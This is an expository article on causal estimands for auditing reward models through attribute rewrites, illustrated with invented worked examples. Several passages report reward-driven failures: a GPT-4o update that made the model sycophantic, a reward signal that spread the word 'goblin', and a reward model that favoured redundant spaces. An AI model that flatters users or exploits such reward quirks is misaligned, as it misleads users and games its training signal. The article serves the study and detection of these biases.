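# Causal estimands for text attributes when auditing reward models

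## Reward scores, attribute rewrites and the causal question

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train language models, choose among candidate answers and compare systems. Most reward models are themselves fine-tuned language models, so nobody can tell by inspecting them which properties of a text raise the score. Auditors instead test properties such as length, bulleted lists or flattery one at a time. In a common test, a language model rewrites responses to change the property, and the auditor compares the scores of the two versions. This is a causal study with text as the treatment. Like any causal study, it can answer several different questions, and the average score change means little until the auditor has specified which one.

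A reward model gives response y to prompt x a score R(x, y). Many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to relate scores to preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ under this model as σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of two points gives a probability of about 0.88, and a deficit of one point gives about 0.27. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, adding ten points to every response to one prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged. A score of 5 on a cooking question and 1 on a political one therefore does not necessarily mean that the cooking answer is better, which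 is a problem when someone averages scores across prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the language model a prompt, scores its responses, and uses the scores to update the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. Any attribute that raises the score therefore tends to become more common, whether or not the developer wants it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process and discusses an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update after three days.

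OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later rose further. Investigators compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, favoured the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison was enough to find the source of the habit, and OpenAI removed the signal from training. However, it does not establish whether the word itself raised the score. The signal was meant to reward playful writing, and an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so much of the increase might remain if the word were removed.

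Both investigations began after the behaviour had reached users. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, argue for examining the reward model itself before anyone optimises a language model against it. Their method works without access to the weights, by submitting texts and reading the scores. Among other things, they found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often gives a higher score to a response with redundant spaces between the words. Few people would have thought to check for that, and it is hard to see how extra spaces could indicate a better answer. A preference for lists or length is harder to judge, because both often accompany things readers value.

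### Attributes, counterfactual pairs and potential outcomes

An attribute is a property that a response has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0). Wang and colleagues pair a description in ordinary language with a classifier that checks whether the description applies to a text. A short program that looks for bullets and numbers is enough to detect lists, but the classifier for flattery is more likely to be another language model. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) also give the classifier the prompt, since some attributes make no sense without it. Whether a recipe is helpful, for example, depends on whether the user asked about cooking or history. The yes-or-no form is a simplification, so an auditor who studies length has to decide where "long" begins.

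The rewriter is the language model that the auditor instructs to change the attribute and nothing else. The result is a counterfactual pair, two responses to the same prompt that are meant to differ only in the attribute. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the prompt is a question about what regular exercise does for health. The base response names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a single sentence, and the other response gives the same benefits as a numbered list. But the wording also changes, from "improved mood" to "mood elevation". If the reward model gives higher scores to clinical phrasing, some of the score change comes from the wording rather than the numbering.

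Behind the pair an auditor actually holds stands an ideal pair, which statisticians would describe with the language of potential outcomes. For each prompt and response, imagine the version with the attribute, Y(1), and the version without it, Y(0), alike in every other respect. The scores they would get are R(X, Y(1)) and R(X, Y(0)), with capital letters because prompt and response are random draws from some population. The difference between these scores is the effect of the attribute on that one response. A dataset contains only one of the two versions. (Readers who know the statistical literature should watch the notation: Y usually stands there for the measured outcome, whereas here Y is a text and the measurement is R.)

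Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The effect of a list" is therefore incomplete until the auditor specifies what replaces the list, such as a paragraph with the same items or a shorter answer that omits some. Holland also required that each unit could have received either treatment, so he accepted a pupil's schooling as a cause of a test result but not the pupil's race or gender.

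Lists meet that requirement easily, since the same advice can be written as bullets or as sentences, but other attributes do not always meet it. Reber and colleagues tried to vary the sentiment of a reply that had none, because it only asked whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". For such a response, it is doubtful that Y(1) and Y(0) exist in any useful sense.

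With potential outcomes in hand an auditor can state an estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to define it in precise terms outside any statistical model, before they turn to the estimator (the procedure) and the estimate (the number that comes out). One estimand recurs throughout the subject, the average effect on the treated:

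ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

Here E is the mean over the population, and the bar restricts it to responses that already have the attribute. An auditor might estimate the ATT for lists by drawing 500 responses with lists, having the rewriter turn each list into prose, and averaging the drop in score. The mean effect over all responses, or over those without a list, is a different estimand and can differ in value and even in sign.

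### The naive difference and what it contains

The simplest estimator needs no rewriter. The reward model scores a collection of existing responses, and the estimate is the mean score of those with the attribute minus the mean score of those without it. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method and the resulting quantity the naive difference. They object that the two groups differ in more than the attribute. If the negative reviews in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting, a reward model that penalizes those flaws but is insensitive to sentiment could appear to reward positive sentiment.

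An artificial example illustrates the size of the problem. An auditor has 100 responses, 50 to how-to prompts and 50 to prompts that ask for an opinion. Lists are common in the how-to responses and rare in the opinions. Scores depend only on the kind of prompt and whether the response contains a list.

| Kind of prompt | Responses with a list | Responses without a list | Score with a list | Score without a list |
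|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to | 40 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Opinion | 10 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, a list adds two points to a how-to answer and takes one point from an opinion. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which strongly favoured lists on 64 how-to prompts but showed no such preference on a broad mixture of 512 prompts.

The responses with a list have a mean score of (40 × 5 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 4.0, and those without a list have a mean of (10 × 3 + 40 × 1) / 50 = 1.4. The naive difference is 2.6, which is larger than the effect of a list on any response in the collection.

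To see where the excess comes from, start with what the auditor observes. A response with a list shows its Y(1), and a response without one shows its Y(0). Leaving the prompt out of the notation, this gives

naive difference = E[R(Y(1)) | W = 1] − E[R(Y(0)) | W = 0].

The two means concern different responses. To bring them together, subtract and add the mean score that the responses with lists would have got without their lists, E[R(Y(0)) | W = 1]. Subtracting it from the mean on the left produces the ATT. Adding it back leaves a comparison between the two groups with no lists in either:

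naive difference = ATT + (E[R(Y(0)) | W = 1] − E[R(Y(0)) | W = 0]).

The bracketed term is the content difference, which is how much higher the responses with lists would have scored than the others even without the lists. *Selection Problem*, a section of an online textbook, calls this quantity selection bias, its usual name in statistics.

In the example, removing the lists from the 50 responses that have them would cost 40 of them two points and gain 10 of them one point. The ATT is therefore (40 × 2 + 10 × (−1)) / 50 = 1.4. Without their lists these responses would average (40 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 2.6, against 1.4 for the responses that never had one, a content difference of 1.2. The naive difference of 2.6 thus consists of 1.4 points of effect and 1.2 points that come from how-to answers scoring higher than opinions. (That 1.4 and 2.6 each turn up twice is an accident of the round numbers.)

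Changing the effects of lists while keeping the same 100 responses shows how misleading the naive difference can be. If a list made no difference to any score, the naive difference would still be 1.2. If the reward model took one point off every response with a list, those responses would still score 0.2 higher on average, and an auditor who relied on the naive difference would report that the model slightly favours lists, even though it penalises every one. A larger sample would not help, since a million responses in the same proportions would give the same means.

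The 1.2 points may also not measure quality at all. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, preferences between answers to the same prompt do not determine how a how-to answer should score relative to an opinion. The two-point gap between these baselines may be an arbitrary offset that training does not penalize, and the naive difference wrongly attributes it to lists.

Comparing responses only with others to the same prompt removes that offset. Wang and colleagues describe a version that samples many responses to each prompt, subtracts the mean score of those without the attribute from the mean score of those with it, and averages the differences over prompts. They did not use it because responses with a rare attribute are hard to sample in sufficient number. The goblin investigation worked within tasks in much the same way. Responses to the same prompt can still differ in other ways that affect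 the score. For example, a response formatted as a list may also cover more steps, and the extra steps raise the score themselves.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a case where they had good reason to expect an answer near zero. Instead of a reward model, they used a sentiment classifier, whose score should depend on whether a film review is positive and hardly at all on how long it is. They resampled a set of reviews so that the share of long ones rose from 50% to 100% among the positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among the negative. Although the classifier stayed the same, the naive difference for length changed strongly with the mix of reviews, while estimates from rewritten reviews stayed close to zero.

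If responses got lists at random, then on average the content difference would be zero and the naive difference would equal the ATT. But language models use lists where the content seems to suit them, so the two groups differ in content.

### Scoring machines and human readers

Social scientists faced these questions earlier, with people rather than a reward model giving the scores. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) discusses an experiment in which respondents read a political candidate's biography and rate the candidate from 0 to 100. The researcher wants to know how mentioning military service affects the rating. A "codebook function" maps each biography to 1 if it mentions service and 0 if it doesn't, which is the same role the attribute classifier has in an audit. Each respondent reads and rates only one biography, so the researcher never learns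 how the same person would have reacted to the other version.

Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. He described two solutions. The statistical solution, used in survey experiments, is to treat some units and not others, and to estimate only an average effect over the population. The scientific solution relies on a unit that behaves the same way every time, as when someone flicks a light switch to learn what it does. It requires what Holland called temporal stability, meaning that the result without the treatment doesn't depend on when it is measured, and causal transience, meaning that measuring that result once doesn't change the unit for the next trial.

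Human readers fail the second condition because someone who has read about a candidate's military record cannot then read a version of the biography that omits it as if for the first time. A reward model with fixed weights meets both conditions about as well as anything can, because it returns the same score for the same text today and after a million other queries, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A language model that samples its verdicts is less consistent, though averaging over repeated calls can remove the noise. Holland warned that a scientist who trusts laboratory equipment in this way is making an assumption that no test can fully confirm, but the assumption is mild for a model whose weights don't change.

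An auditor can therefore score any text as often as needed, and can score both texts in a pair with the same reward model. But one of those texts is missing. When a response contains a list, nobody has written a version that says the same thing without one, so the rewriter has to supply it. In the survey experiment, by contrast, the researcher can have both biographies but is missing a reaction to one of them. Errors in the audit come from how the rewrite is written and from which prompts and responses were chosen.

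Unlimited queries do not remove the bias from the naive difference. Even in a survey, randomly assigning biographies to respondents makes the groups of readers comparable, but not the biographies. If biographies that mention military service also tend to mention leadership, the ratings will reflect both. Egami and colleagues therefore need an extra assumption, which they call sufficiency, that whatever else in the texts affects the ratings is unrelated, on average, to the coded attribute. They point out that this assumption could easily fail. For example, two biographies may both state that the candidate served, and one may add that the service ended in a dishonourable discharge. Readers will respond differently to the two biographies even though the codebook treats them alike.

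An audit of existing responses resembles a survey in which every respondent has read every biography. This removes uncertainty about the readers but leaves the texts as unbalanced as before. Rescoring the 100 responses in the example would return the same means of 4.0 and 1.4 every time, and differences in content would still account for 1.2 points of the gap. To remove those points, the auditor needs the 40 how-to answers and the 10 opinions as they would have read without their lists.

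## What the rewrite changes and what it holds fixed

Removing the list from a how-to answer also changes other parts of the text. The items have to become sentences with verbs and connecting words, and the numerals that ordered the steps must disappear or become "first" and "then". The auditor can only replace one whole text with another, and several properties usually change at once. To interpret the score change, the auditor has to decide which of those properties belong to the attribute and which should have stayed the same.

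### Attributes as latent treatments

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use the term "latent treatment" for a property that an experimenter can change only by changing the text that contains it. They describe a text with two functions. The codebook function, g, codes whether the text has the property, and h records everything else in the text that affects how readers respond. The analyst chooses g but does not know h, and a new text written to change the value of g may also change the value of h.

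Choosing g is part of defining the treatment. Egami and colleagues give the example of coding whether a political candidate is a lawyer. A researcher could search biographies for the word "lawyer" or for a wider set of terms such as "attorney", "JD" and "law school", and the two rules will classify some biographies differently. Whether a rule is correct depends on the research question, but a rule can fit its label well or badly, and researchers are often tempted to give a specific rule a general label. If an auditor detects flattery by searching for "great question", they measure the effect of that phrase, and calling it the effect of flattery would overstate the result.

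Writing the texts by hand does not guarantee that only g changes. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text treatments from two leading political science journals. All 29 of the survey experiments studied a latent treatment, and in 66% of them some other property of the text might explain the result. One experiment they criticise was meant to measure how appealing to ethnic or community identity affects voter turnout. But the treatment text also encouraged people to vote and named the month of the election, while the control text encouraged them to recycle. Nearly all the survey experiments also used a single text per condition, so each result is specific to the other content of that text. An audit can avoid this by averaging over thousands of different responses, but if the rewriter changes the same extra property every time, adding more pairs will not remove that property's effect.

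### Versions of a treatment

In his 2016 article "Does water kill?", the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that a causal question has no definite answer until someone specifies the treatment. A swig of fresh water is normally harmless, but one from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak could be fatal. Hernán advised specifying the treatment until no meaningful vagueness remains. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a review of causal methods, versions of a treatment can still differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect.

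Reber and colleagues, who cite Hernán on this point, compare asking a rewriter to make a response more helpful with asking it to do so by "providing additional relevant information or clarification". Under the first instruction, the rewriter might reorganise the response, correct a mistake or soften the tone, while the second favours adding material. These are different interventions, and a reward model could respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other.

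Length has the same problem, and epidemiologists have debated a close parallel, obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses Hernán and Taubman's claim that the effect of obesity itself is ill defined, because losing weight through exercise may affect mortality differently from losing it through liposuction. The article objects that this view would stop epidemiologists from treating states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* replies that a hypothetical intervention must be specific but need not be feasible. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes a different framework, in which causes exist whether or not anyone intervenes, and manipulations are just a convenient way to learn about them.

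Even on that last view, length has no single effect for an auditor to measure. Suppose a reward model adds points for examples and deducts points for padding. Both make a response longer, so the effect of 100 more words depends on what the words are. Published work on reward models has used both kinds of lengthening. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, wanted to change length without changing meaning, so they inserted filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences. Reber and colleagues told their rewriter to make answers longer and "change *nothing* else". In one published example, it expanded a terse note that solid-state drives come in smaller sizes into a fuller explanation, and the score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. One of these methods could therefore show an effect of length when the other doesn't, and both results could be correct.

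Even one instruction can produce several versions. In the same set of examples, the rewriter changed the sentiment of replies from a chatbot dataset. Advice to try some relaxation techniques became "It's great to try" them, which alters only the tone. A reply about what a criminal justice degree can provide became one about what it cannot, and its score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. A reply asking what the user meant by "task rabbit" became an explanation of the service, and its score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. An average over such rewrites mixes the effect of tone with the effects of contradicting the original claim and of explaining instead of asking for clarification.

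A property that a writer chose also differs from one that somebody imposed. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out that mothers who choose to start breastfeeding may continue for longer, or in a different way, than mothers whom a programme persuades to start. Similarly, when a model writes a list unprompted, the content probably divides into items. A rewriter that has to turn connected reasoning into bullets will produce a different sort of list.

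### The rewriter in the estimand

One response to all this is to write the rewriter into the estimand. Let Re(x, y, w) be the text that the rewriter returns when the auditor gives it prompt x and response y and asks for attribute value w. For responses that already have the attribute, the effect that the audit measures is

ATT_Re = E[R(X, Y) − R(X, Re(X, Y, 0)) | W = 1].

Re stands for a particular language model with its instruction and settings, and the mean also covers the different rewrites the model might produce on repeated attempts. Reber and colleagues, for instance, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Using another model would change the estimand even if the instruction stayed the same.

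ATT_Re differs from the ideal ATT only in the second text, where the rewrite stands in for Y(0). Reber and colleagues define the rewrite error as the score of the rewrite minus the score of the ideal counterfactual:

ε₀ = R(X, Re(X, Y, 0)) − R(X, Y(0)).

Substituting this into the formula above gives

ATT_Re = ATT − E[ε₀ | W = 1].

If the rewriter also corrects typos, and the corrections add 0.3 points on average, the measured effect is 0.3 points too low. The auditor cannot calculate the error for any single response, because Y(0) is missing.

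An auditor can treat ATT_Re either as an imperfect measurement of the ATT or as the quantity of interest. The first reading is reasonable for lists, because most people would roughly agree on what the same advice looks like in prose, and the rewriter can be seen as an instrument with some error. People would not agree in the same way on the less helpful version of a good answer. It could leave out a step, get one wrong or bury the answer under caveats, and these versions would get different scores. For helpfulness, then, the choice of rewriter and instruction determines which counterfactual the audit is about, and a reader needs to know both the rewriting model and the instruction to interpret the average.

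Reber and colleagues divide a response into three parts: the attribute W; the properties Z that the rewriter never changes, such as topic and language; and the properties ξ (xi) that it may change, such as grammatical structure. Which properties belong in Z depends on the rewriter. For example, a careful rewriter might not change spelling, which would put spelling in Z rather than ξ.

Reber and colleagues developed their instructions by trial and error, generating rewrites, reading them and adjusting the wording. This is sensible, but every adjustment changes the estimand. Egami and colleagues warn of the same problem with codebook functions, where a researcher who revises the definition of a treatment while looking at the results can end up with one that happens to produce an effect in that sample. They recommend developing the codebook on one part of the data and estimating the effect once,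 on the rest. Auditors could do the same with instructions by choosing the wording with one set of responses and reporting the score change on another.

### Isolated and natural effects

Suppose the rewriter and the codebook are settled. It is still open what should happen to the non-focal text, meaning everything in the response other than the attribute. Write a response as a pair (w, c), where w is the attribute and c is the non-focal text, and leave the prompt out of the notation. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define an isolated effect, which for a reward model becomes

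isolated effect = E[R(1, C) − R(0, C)], with C drawn from P*.

P* is a distribution over non-focal text that the analyst chooses, and it is the same for both scores. The same researchers had earlier defined a natural effect, in Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*:

natural effect = E[R(1, C) | W = 1] − E[R(0, C) | W = 0].

Here C follows its own distribution in each group, so texts with the attribute and texts without it each keep the other properties they usually have.

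For a reward model, the natural effect is the same as the naive difference, which is how much higher responses with the attribute score on average than responses without it. In the list example, this difference was a biased estimate of the ATT, but it is an exact measure of the natural effect. It does not predict how the score changes when someone edits the attribute. Like any naive difference, it should compare responses to the same prompt.

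The 2023 paper uses optimism as an example because optimism tends to occur with positive emotion. In a hypothetical audit with invented numbers, a user who failed to get a job asks whether to apply again next year, and an auditor collects 100 replies. A reply is optimistic if it predicts success, and it has positive emotion if it uses warm, happy language.

| Non-focal text | Optimistic replies | Other replies | Score if optimistic | Score if not |
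|---|---|---|---|---|
| With positive emotion | 45 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Without positive emotion | 5 | 45 | 1.5 | 1 |

Optimism adds half a point in both rows, so the isolated effect is 0.5 whatever mixture of rows the auditor chooses for P*. The optimistic replies have a mean score of (45 × 3.5 + 5 × 1.5) / 50 = 3.3, and the others have a mean of (5 × 3 + 45 × 1) / 50 = 1.2. The natural effect is the difference between these means, 2.1. Of this, 1.6 points come from positive emotion, which adds two points and appears in 90% of the optimistic replies but only 10% of the others.

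The gap between the two effects depends on how closely the properties are correlated and how much the accompanying ones affect the outcome. In an invented example from Fong and Grimmer, negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout by 8 percentage points when the rest of the advertisement has the same distribution in both groups. The plain difference between the groups is 10.7 points, which is proportionally a much smaller gap than the one between 0.5 and 2.1.

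The isolated effect is the one to use when deciding what to fix. Lin and colleagues describe machine-written texts that contain factual errors and also tend to use inflammatory language. If readers react badly, a developer can't tell from a combined effect whether to correct the errors, the language or both. In the optimism example, a developer who saw only the 2.1 might start penalising predictions of success, even though most of the advantage comes from warm wording.

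The natural effect is more useful for predicting which responses will score highest. If a system generates several replies and shows the user the top one, it chooses among whole texts. An estimate of how strongly this favours optimistic replies, whatever the reason, should therefore include the effect of their warmth.

If optimism and emotion interact, the sign of the isolated effect can depend on the mixture of warm and cool replies. Suppose that a prediction of success without any warmth seems dismissive and scores 0 instead of 1.5. Optimism now adds half a point to a warm reply and takes a point off a cool one. With the mixture found in all 100 replies, half of them warm, the isolated effect is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. With the mixture found in the optimistic replies, 90% of them warm, it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. An auditor could therefore truthfully report either that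 the reward model penalises optimism or that it rewards it. The isolated effect is defined only once P* is specified, just as the effect of a list is defined only once the alternative to the list is specified.

### When length is part of helpfulness

Positive emotion accompanies optimism, but a writer could often leave it out. Length is harder to separate from helpfulness, because extra steps and explanations add words. Researchers who study causal mechanisms would call length a mediator, a variable through which a treatment produces some of its effect. They would distinguish the total effect of helpfulness from its controlled direct effect, the effect with length fixed at a chosen value.

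Let R(h, l) be the score of a response with helpfulness h and length l, and let L(1) and L(0) be the lengths that the response would have if its author wrote it to be helpful or not. Then

total effect = E[R(1, L(1)) − R(0, L(0))]

controlled direct effect at length l = E[R(1, l) − R(0, l)].

Suppose a user asks how to unblock a sink. A poor reply mentions one method vaguely in 100 words, and a helpful reply explains three methods and their risks in 200. The rewriter also produces a version of the helpful reply cut to 100 words and a version of the poor reply padded to 200. A reward model gives these invented scores:

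| Reply | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 | 2.5 |
| Helpful | 3.5 | 5 |

The total effect is 5 − 2 = 3. The controlled direct effect is 1.5 at 100 words and 2.5 at 200, so the effect of helpfulness "with length bias removed" is ambiguous. Padding the poor reply raises its score by only half a point, so length alone has little effect on this reward model's scores. Cutting the helpful reply lowers its score by 1.5 points, probably because the cut removed some of the methods and warnings. An auditor who fixes length at 100 words removes part of the help and then concludes that helpfulness has little effect on the score.

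Fong and Grimmer generally advise against this kind of adjustment. Their example is the tone of a negative campaign advertisement. Someone might deliver an attack cheerfully, but the tone is normally a consequence of attacking, so they treat it as part of the treatment and would not adjust for it. By the same reasoning, an auditor should usually let a more helpful answer be longer.

The total effect has its own weakness, since it credits helpfulness with any points the reward model gives for length alone. If the model only counted words, the helpful reply would still score higher than the poor one because it is longer, so the total effect would be positive, but the controlled direct effect would be zero at every length. An auditor who suspects that a model rewards length needs both quantities, with the controlled direct effect estimated at more than one length.

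Fixing length also brings back the problem of versions. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials*, a medical paper on mediation, had to assume that every way of bringing patients to a given level of physical activity would have the same effect on how well their legs worked. The paper acknowledges that this was at best approximately true. A rewriter can likewise reach 100 words by cutting a greeting or by cutting a safety warning.

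The comparison with medicine is limited because patients in a trial receive the treatment before they become more or less active. Helpfulness and length are both properties of a finished response, and the reward model receives the whole text before scoring it. Calling length a consequence of helpfulness is therefore a claim about how people and language models write. Kim and colleagues allow content and length to influence each other, which seems realistic because saying more takes more words and a word limit restricts what a writer can say. But this means that how much of a response's length results from its helpfulness can't be determined from the scores alone.

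In practice, the instruction given to the rewriter determines which effect is estimated. Telling it to add relevant information will give something close to the total effect, while telling it to keep the word count will give a controlled direct effect. The common instruction to change nothing else is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether length may change.

### Mediators inside the reward model

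A recent method applies these definitions to the internals of a reward model. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted to reduce the influence of length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. Their treatment is the whole input, x, which consists of a prompt and a response. The outcome is the score r. The mediator m(x) is the activity of certain neurons, the internal units of the network, when it processes that input. For two responses to one prompt, they define

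total effect = r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

controlled direct effect = r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

The total effect is the ordinary difference between the two scores. For the controlled direct effect, they fixed the selected neurons at m*, each neuron's median activity over a validation set, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They also tried a natural direct effect, r(x₁, m(x₂)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)), in which the neurons keep their values from the second input while the model scores the first. They kept the medians because these gave the best results on reward model benchmarks.

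None of these quantities is the effect of an attribute, because the two inputs can differ in accuracy, tone or any other respect, and no W appears in the formulas. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect would give the contribution of length only if the selected neurons carried information about length and about nothing that deserves a reward. So the argument depends on how Shinoda and colleagues chose the neurons.

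They took 500 examples from a benchmark and calculated the rank correlation between each neuron's activity and each measured feature, such as the number of characters. For each feature they selected the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations, and they tuned how many to select on the same 500 examples. This method has the same weakness as the naive difference. A neuron that is active for long responses may be tracking length or detail, which long responses tend to have. The correlation would look the same either way, but if the neuron tracks detail, holding its activity fixed removes a legitimate reason for a high score.

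The results partly support the choice. If the selected neurons carry the bias, fixing them should weaken it. In GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. In FsfairX, a larger reward model, the share for length barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%, and the share for bold text rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the difference to fixing fewer neurons in FsfairX, about 1,900 against 21,500 in GRM. That may be right, but it means the selected neurons in FsfairX carried very little of the preference for length. The researchers acknowledge that their simple causal graph may work less well when many parts of the network carry the signal.

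Fixing the neurons in GRM when it was used to choose training data for a Llama model raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark from 37.5% to 41.9%. This supports the intervention as a way to get better training data, but it does not show what the neurons represent, because many changes to the reward could produce a better model. Pairs like those of Kim and colleagues would test that more directly. If the neurons represent length, fixing them should shrink the score gap between a response and a padded version with the same meaning, but not change the gap between two responses of equal length where one is wrong.

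### Combinations that hardly ever occur

The reason to fix everything except the attribute is that when two properties change together, an auditor cannot tell which one changed the score. Kim and colleagues picture natural responses as lying on a surface in a space whose dimensions are content and length. An ordinary edit moves along the surface and changes both. To change length alone, they have to leave the surface and create a response that would not normally occur. They deliberately build such responses to train reward models to judge content.

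Lin and colleagues (2023) preferred natural effects for the opposite reason. Optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so they found it hard to say what the effect of optimism would mean without that emotion. In the second version of the job example, the negative isolated effect of −0.25 depends on the low score for cool optimism, a combination that appears in only 5 of the 100 replies. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, mention angry reviews, which tend to contain profanity; few people write angry reviews in polite language.

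Formally, the comparison requires overlap, meaning that for any non-focal text c included in the average, the probability that W = 1 given C = c must lie strictly between 0 and 1. This would always fail if c contained every detail of the wording, because a complete text either has the attribute or lacks it. When overlap fails in existing responses, analysts have nothing to compare. A rewriter hides the problem because it returns some text for almost any request, and the reward model scores that text however strange it is. The score accurately reflects how the reward model treats that text, but if nobody writes such responses, it may be weak evidence of how the model ranks the ones people do write.

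Rarity is a weaker objection when someone will optimise against the reward model. Redundant spaces like those in the study by Wang and colleagues are rare in ordinary text, but training could make them common if they raise the reward. An auditor looking for such weaknesses has good reason to test unnatural combinations. An auditor who wants to describe how the model treats ordinary answers should hold fixed only what a writer could plausibly have kept the same.

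Some properties cannot occur without the attribute. For these, Fong and Grimmer suggest either measuring the property and adjusting for it or including it in the definition of the treatment. The numerals in a numbered list belong in the definition, because a prose version that kept them at the start of each item would still be a list. The number of steps doesn't need to be included, because a paragraph can contain as many steps as a list. An auditor can count the steps in both versions and discard the pairs that don't match.

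## Averages over all responses, those with the attribute and those without it

Discarding pairs whose step counts don't match makes the remaining comparisons cleaner, but it changes which responses the average covers. If the rewriter mostly loses steps when a list is long, the average will mainly describe short lists. Every audit involves choosing which responses to average over, and the choice matters because an attribute usually affects some responses more than others. Statisticians have names for the averages over the three most common sets: all responses, those with the attribute and those without it.

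### Three averages from one set of scores

One is the ATT, which covers only responses that already have the attribute. The average treatment effect (ATE) covers every response in the population, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only those that lack the attribute:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0].

All three average the same difference, the score with the attribute minus the score without it. Since every response either has the attribute or lacks it, the ATE is a weighted average of the other two:

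ATE = P(W = 1) × ATT + P(W = 0) × ATU.

In the list example, where a list adds two points to a how-to answer and subtracts one from an opinion, the ATT was 1.4. Of the 50 responses without a list, 10 are how-to answers and 40 are opinions, so the ATU is (10 × 2 + 40 × (−1)) / 50 = −0.4. Half of all the responses have a list, so the ATE is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

An auditor with one reward model and one set of 100 responses could report that lists raise the reward, lower it or raise it slightly. All three reports would be correct, and collecting more data would not make them agree.

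*A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) puts the choice in a general form. Let τ(x) be the average effect among units with characteristics x, let f(x) describe how common those units are, and let h(x) be a weight that the analyst chooses. The estimand is then

τ_h = ∫ τ(x) h(x) f(x) dx / ∫ h(x) f(x) dx,

and each h defines a different target population. In the list example x has only two values, how-to and opinion, which are equally common. Equal weights give the ATE. Weighting each kind by the share of its responses that have a list gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4, the ATT, and swapping the two weights gives the ATU.

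The ATT and the ATU also depend on which responses have the attribute. If a language model answered the same 50 how-to prompts and 50 opinion prompts, and put a list in every how-to answer and in none of the opinion answers, the ATT would be 2 and the ATU −1. If it used lists at random, both would be about 0.5. The ATE is 0.5 in both cases because the prompts and the reward model are the same. The ATE does depend on the mix of prompts, and would be 1.7 with 90 how-to prompts and 10 opinion prompts.

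The ATTs from two audits may differ because the reward models score lists differently, or only because the responses came from language models that write differently. Scoring the same responses with both reward models removes the second explanation.

### Matching the average to the question

The mean score of the 100 responses under different uses of lists shows what each average is good for.

| Where the responses use lists | Mean score |
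|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.0 |
| In every response | 2.5 |
| As they do now | 2.7 |
| In how-to answers only | 3.0 |

(These means run across prompts, so the levels are partly arbitrary. The differences between rows are safe, because every row contains the same prompts.)

An auditor who wants to know how much lists contributed to the scores of existing responses needs the ATT. Removing every list would lower the mean score from 2.7 to 2.0, a total loss of 70 points, or 1.4 for each of the 50 responses that had a list. A developer who plans to strip the formatting from a set of answers before scoring them would also need the ATT.

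The ATU describes what would happen if the remaining 50 responses got lists too. The mean would fall from 2.7 to 2.5, an average loss of 0.4 for each response changed. In other fields, *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends the ATU for planning the expansion of a programme to people who are currently untreated. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of a breastfeeding programme, where the effect among mothers who did not attend would show how much a more convincing promotion campaign could gain.

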